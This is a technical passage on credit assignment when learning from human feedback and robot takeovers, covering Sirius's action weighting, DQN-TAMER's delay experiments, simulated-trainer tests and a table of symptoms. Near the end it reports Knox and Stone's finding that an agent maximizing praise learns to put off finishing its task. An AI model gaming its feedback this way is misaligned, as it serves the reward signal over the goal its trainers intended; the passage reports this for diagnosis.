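When a person takes control of a robot, the log records exactly when it happened, but the fault lies earlier. GAINS penalized only the last step before a takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, instead treated the last 15 robot actions as suspect. Their system, Sirius, trains a robot arm to imitate recorded actions, both human and its own. The learner chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average of

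$$w(c)\,\log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}.$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of the data that belongs to class $c$, and $P^*(c)$ is the share the designer wants it to have. Sirius gives half of the total weight to human actions during takeovers and gives no weight to the 15 actions before each takeover. The table shows an example with a made-up dataset.

| Kind of action | Share of the data | Desired share | Weight |
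|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Human action during a takeover | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Last 15 robot actions before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot action | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |

Liu and colleagues chose 15 actions because their operator took about two seconds on average to react to a fault, and the robot made about 15 decisions in that time. When they gave those actions the same weight as other robot actions, performance fell on both simulated tasks they tested. This supports leaving out the moments before a takeover, but doesn't establish that 15 is the best number. Each task had only one operator, so another person might need a different number.

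A window as long as the average reaction time is probably too short. If reaction times vary evenly around two seconds, a two-second window misses the start of half the faults, and the robot goes on imitating their first few actions. A longer window would catch more of them but would also discard some good actions. This does fairly little harm in Sirius, because an action with zero weight is only ignored, and the robot can still learn it from other recordings. Widening the window would do more harm in methods that penalize suspect actions, such as GAINS.

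However, the fault may not have a clear beginning. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the robot's progress was already lower than usual before they took over. They seem to have stepped in because the robot was stalling, so the delay included the time they needed to notice this. If the software can measure progress, a window that starts where progress stopped may suit such cases better than a fixed number of actions.

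Other takeovers come before anything has gone wrong. *MILE* (2025) models a person's decision to take over as depending on their prediction that the robot will fail. If the prediction comes early enough, all the actions before the takeover may have been good, and a fixed window discards them. Keeping the original record lets a designer change the window later and retrain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends logging the robot's own control, the takeover and the robot's resumed control as separate segments, along with what triggered the takeover.

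### Where the correction begins

The boundary is even less clear when a robot plans several actions at once. If it plans 16 steps at a time, a sequence that starts five steps before a takeover contains five robot actions and 11 human ones. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) counts a sequence as a correction only if the person controlled every step. A 40-step takeover then provides 25 usable sequences, each starting one step after the previous one.

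One of the training methods in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) follows the same rule and also discards the first few sequences of each takeover. This makes sense if people need a moment to get the robot under control. Human actions later in a takeover are still an imperfect guide. In *Q-OIL*, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections.

Showing an operator what a robot plans to do can make it unnecessary to search backward for the fault. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that overlays the robot's planned motion on the real workspace before the robot moves. If the operator takes over, the system pairs the abandoned plan with what the operator did from the same position, and the robot learns to prefer the operator's version. This works only if the operator can see the problem in the plan. If the danger becomes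 visible only once the robot is moving, the operator will still take over late.

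## Testing whether credit lands on the right action

An agent can perform well even if its learner often credits the wrong action. In a slow task, almost any credit rule will credit the right action, and in a task with long runs of the same action, a signal can be off by many steps without doing harm. The task's own rewards can also make up for misplaced feedback. In GUIDE's treasure hunt, Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly agents uncovered the maze. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents explored more efficiently than agents trained on the game's reward alone, but later in training the two groups were about equal. Comparing them only at the end would not have shown this benefit of feedback, so it probably would not have shown an error in the feedback's timing either.

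Timing problems can be hard to see from success rates alone. *CARE* (2026), a study of robots that transport objects under human guidance, delayed the operator's response to the robot by up to two seconds. The success rate changed less than the share of runs in which the robot lost track of the operator or stalled.

Designers can test attribution more directly by counting correct assignments with a simulated trainer, training an agent with deliberately wrong delays, looking for the time shift that best predicts recorded feedback, or asking trainers to mark on a replay which actions they were judging.

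### Counting correct assignments with a simulated trainer

A simulated trainer is a program that picks an action to judge, waits for a random delay and sends a signal. Unlike a person pressing a button, it can record the target $z_j$ of every signal $j$. Over $N$ signals, the average credit that reaches the target is

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_{z_j j}.$$

It also helps to count how often the target gets any credit. The table gives both numbers for a trainer whose signals arrive 0, 1 or 2 steps late with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

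| Credit rule | Targets that get some credit | Average credit on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Newest action only (timestamp matching) | 30% | 0.30 |
| Fixed shift of one step | 60% | 0.60 |
| Newest two actions equally | 90% | 0.45 |
| Newest three actions equally | 100% | 0.33 |
| Newest four actions equally | 100% | 0.25 |
| Newest three actions, correct probabilities | 100% | 0.46 |

Widening an evenly weighted window from one action to two raises the average credit given to the right action, because the wider window includes that action for most signals. Widening it further mostly adds credit to the wrong actions. The fixed shift has the highest average, but it assigns 40 percent of signals entirely to the wrong action. Choosing a rule therefore requires both the average credit and the share of signals assigned entirely to the wrong action.

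Designers should score signals near a change of action separately. Suppose 90 percent of signals fall inside long runs of one action, where the learner always credits the right run, and the other 10 percent fall near a change, where it is right half the time. The overall score is 95 percent, even though the learner is only guessing near changes, where correct credit matters most.

### Training with the wrong delays

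The next test is to deliberately give the learner a wrong delay distribution and see how much worse the agent performs. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way with a simulated trainer. The trainer's true delays were those in the table, but the learner assumed that delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps were equally likely.

Their main test was a maze on an 8-by-8 grid, with the agent starting at a distance of five from the goal. The game paid 1 for reaching the goal and charged 0.01 per step. The trainer sent +1 if a move brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 otherwise, though it didn't respond to every move. The researchers compared four learners:

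- **DQN**, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, learned from the game's reward alone.
- **DQN with reward shaping** added each signal to the game's reward as if it had arrived immediately.
- **Deep TAMER** learned from feedback alone and spread each signal over recent actions.
- **DQN-TAMER** trained a DQN and a Deep TAMER model separately and combined them only to choose actions.

DQN-TAMER picks the action with the highest value of

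$$\alpha_q \hat Q(s,a) + \alpha_h \hat H(s,a),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the predicted long-term reward from the game and $\hat H$ is the predicted feedback. Both weights start at 1, and $\alpha_h$ shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at every step. After 20,000 steps it is down to 0.14, so misplaced feedback has less and less influence on what the agent does.

Arakawa and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each setting, after trimming extreme results. Without delay, reward shaping did better than plain DQN. With delay, it did only about as well. This is good evidence that even a delay of one or two steps can matter, because timing was the only difference between the two conditions. Arakawa and colleagues also warn that ignoring the delay can make feedback harmful, but in these results ignoring it only canceled the benefit.

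All the learners that used feedback did worse when it was rare. Deep TAMER did particularly badly, and DQN-TAMER held up best. DQN-TAMER also did best in a separate test where feedback stopped after 30 episodes, both in the maze and in a game where a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Arakawa and colleagues report results with and without delay only for the maze, so the taxi results don't show how much the delay mattered.

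The DQN-TAMER paper concludes that the algorithm works even when the assumed delays are wrong. But it includes no run with the correct delay distribution, so we can't tell whether the wrong one did any harm. Better attribution is unlikely to explain much of DQN-TAMER's advantage over reward shaping. Spreading credit equally over three actions puts an average of 0.33 of the credit on the right action, barely more than the 0.30 from timestamp matching. Keeping human feedback separate from the game's reward, and gradually reducing the feedback's weight, may have mattered more.

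The assumed distribution was also only mildly wrong, with a mean of 1 step instead of 0.8, and it covered every delay that could occur. If the learner had assumed delays of two to four steps, 90 percent of the targets would have received no credit. A thorough test would therefore compare the correct distribution with some that are too early, too late, too narrow and too wide.

A simulated trainer with delays of at most two steps can't show what happens in a task like Atari Bowling, where Warnell and colleagues used a window of 76 steps. The trainer in this test also judged exactly one move per signal, took no longer over hard judgments than easy ones, never raised its standards, and never reacted to a move the agent was about to make. Its rule ignored walls, so it punished any detour that took the agent away from the goal, even a necessary one, and an agent could do badly in this maze even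 if every signal were credited to the right move.

There is little recent evidence from real people. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* compared three window lengths in 2026, but with too few runs to rank them. The most useful recent study, by Zhu and colleagues, concerns takeovers rather than ratings. People supervised a simulated car on a busy highway and were told how much error to tolerate before taking over. After each takeover, they rated how late it was on a four-point scale that ranged from responding to a minor mistake to acting too late to prevent a crash.

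When the learner used these ratings, the car crashed or left the road in 34 percent of test runs. This rose to 58 percent when it used the tolerance that the supervisors had been told to aim for, and to 85 percent with a method that ignored lateness. On this task, rough information about the delay was therefore much better than none, but errors in it raised the failure rate considerably. Zhu and colleagues also tried an earlier method that marks the steps before a takeover as bad, which did poorly when they marked all 30 steps.

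### Finding the shift that best predicts recorded feedback

A designer who has recordings of real training sessions can replay them through the learner with many different shifts. For each shift $d$, the learner trains a feedback model $\hat H_d$ on part of the recording and predicts the signals in the rest. The best shift is

$$\hat d = \arg\min_d \sum_{j \in \text{held out}} \big(h_j - \hat H_d(s_{i(j,d)}, a_{i(j,d)})\big)^2,$$

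where $i(j,d)$ is the step that was running $d$ seconds before signal $j$ arrived. This needs no new sessions. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, for example, trained TAMER on recorded states, actions and spoken feedback.

Emotion researchers often try a range of shifts. *Speech, Head, and Eye-based Cues for Continuous Affect Prediction* (2019) tested 23, from 0 to 4.4 seconds in steps of 0.2. An earlier study described by Khorram and colleagues searched from 0.04 to 10 seconds for the shift with the highest concordance correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the predicted ratings agree with the real ones. The coefficient is 1 only if the two match exactly, so predictions that rise and fall with the ratings but are always too high score lower. It suits ratings made with a cursor, but for positive and negative button presses, the share of correct predictions is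 easier to interpret.

The held-out data should come from separate stretches of the session, with gaps longer than the longest plausible delay. Otherwise a slow-moving cursor makes neighboring ratings so similar that almost any shift will predict them. GUIDE set aside one in five episodes to check its model of the trainer's ratings, and the same split could also serve to compare shifts.

Even the correct shift may predict poorly if the trainer's standards change during a session, as Ji and Chen believe happened with GUIDE's trainers. It is better to take held-out stretches from the whole session than only from the end, when the trainer may have become stricter.

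Small differences between shifts are hard to detect. If each action lasts one second, changing the shift by 0.1 seconds moves about 10 percent of signals to a different action. With 200 held-out signals, the comparison depends on about 20 of them. Even if one shift is right and the other wrong on every one of those 20, the better shift must predict at least 15 correctly for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

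The time shift that best predicts the feedback may also assign credit to something other than the action the trainer was judging. Suppose a robot makes a wrong turn, hits a wall 0.5 seconds later, and gets a "bad" signal 0.3 seconds after that. The trainer was reacting to the turn, so the correct shift is 0.8 seconds. But if the model can easily recognize a collision and can't distinguish a wrong turn from a correct one, a shift of 0.3 seconds will predict the feedback better. The designer can check for this with scripted mistakes like those used for calibration.

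### Asking trainers to mark their targets

With a real trainer, the most direct test is to ask them what each signal was about. After a session, the software replays a random sample of signals, each with the few seconds around it. The trainer marks the action each signal was about without seeing which one the learner credited. Marks used for training can reasonably be limited to difficult cases, but a test limited to those cases would make the learner look worse than it is. If the learner credits the marked action for 80 of 100 signals, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a good rule from a bad one but not to separate two similar rules.

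Showing the trainer some clips twice tests how consistent their marks are. If the marks vary as much as the GAINS operators' did, they can't be used to identify a single 33-millisecond step, but they may still be precise enough to identify the right sequence of actions.

Some feedback doesn't refer to a single action. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that people's decisions to correct a robot depended on its earlier path as well as its current state. If ratings work the same way, trainers need to be able to mark a whole stretch of actions. They should also be able to say that they meant an upcoming action, or that they don't remember.

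No one seems to have published this test for live ratings. The closest is Suhr and Artzi's hand check, which found an error rate of about 7 percent. It measured whether a reward suited the action it was assigned to, which is easier to get right than identifying the action the user had in mind, because praise meant for one good action still counts as correct if it is assigned to another.

In their long experiment, users praised 44.9 percent of actions and criticized 10.1 percent in the first round, compared with 60.3 and 4.7 percent in the last. If all the signs were accurate, shuffling the rewards among the rated actions would give the wrong sign to only about 30 percent of them in the first round and 13 percent in the last. An error rate of 7 percent is better than either, but the share of signals credited to the wrong action could be considerably higher, because a misplaced reward can still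 have the right sign.

### Symptoms and likely causes

An agent's behavior can suggest where to look for an attribution error, but other problems can produce similar behavior. Knox and Stone (2014) found that trainers' generally positive feedback causes problems in tasks that end at a goal. An agent that tries to maximize future praise may learn to put off finishing the task, because finishing ends the praise. This can look as though praise for success was credited to the wrong action. An agent can also learn badly from perfectly timed feedback if its algorithm is designed for a different kind of signal. Shah and colleagues showed that this can happen with COACH when trainers give rewards instead of advantages.

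The last column of the table separates effects that researchers have reported from those that follow only from how the methods work.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent avoids the action that recovers from a mistake | Blame lands on the correction because the shift is too short | Lengthen the shift and see whether predicted feedback for corrections rises | Inferred |
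| Praise strengthens whatever follows success | The shift is too short, or the learner clears its log when a round ends | Look at predicted feedback for the first actions after a success | Inferred |
| The agent puts off finishing a task it can do | Finishing ends a stream of mostly positive feedback | Let the task continue after the agent reaches the goal | Documented by Knox and Stone |
| Results differ sharply between fast and slow trainers | One shift doesn't suit everyone | Calibrate each trainer and compare again | Link with reflexes documented by Zhang and colleagues, cause inferred |
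| Widening the credit window helps at first and then blurs good and bad actions together | The window reaches more targets, then takes in too many neighbors | Use a simulated trainer to measure credit on the target at each width | Inferred for ratings; Zhu and colleagues documented poor results from a wide window before takeovers |
| The agent learns badly even without delay | The algorithm expects a different kind of feedback | Run a simulated trainer with no delay and change the kind of feedback | Documented in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation |

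Sometimes a longer shift corrects the mistake but also makes the agent avoid the harmless action before it. The feedback delay then probably varies too much for any fixed shift to work, and the designer should slow the agent down or spread the credit across several actions instead.
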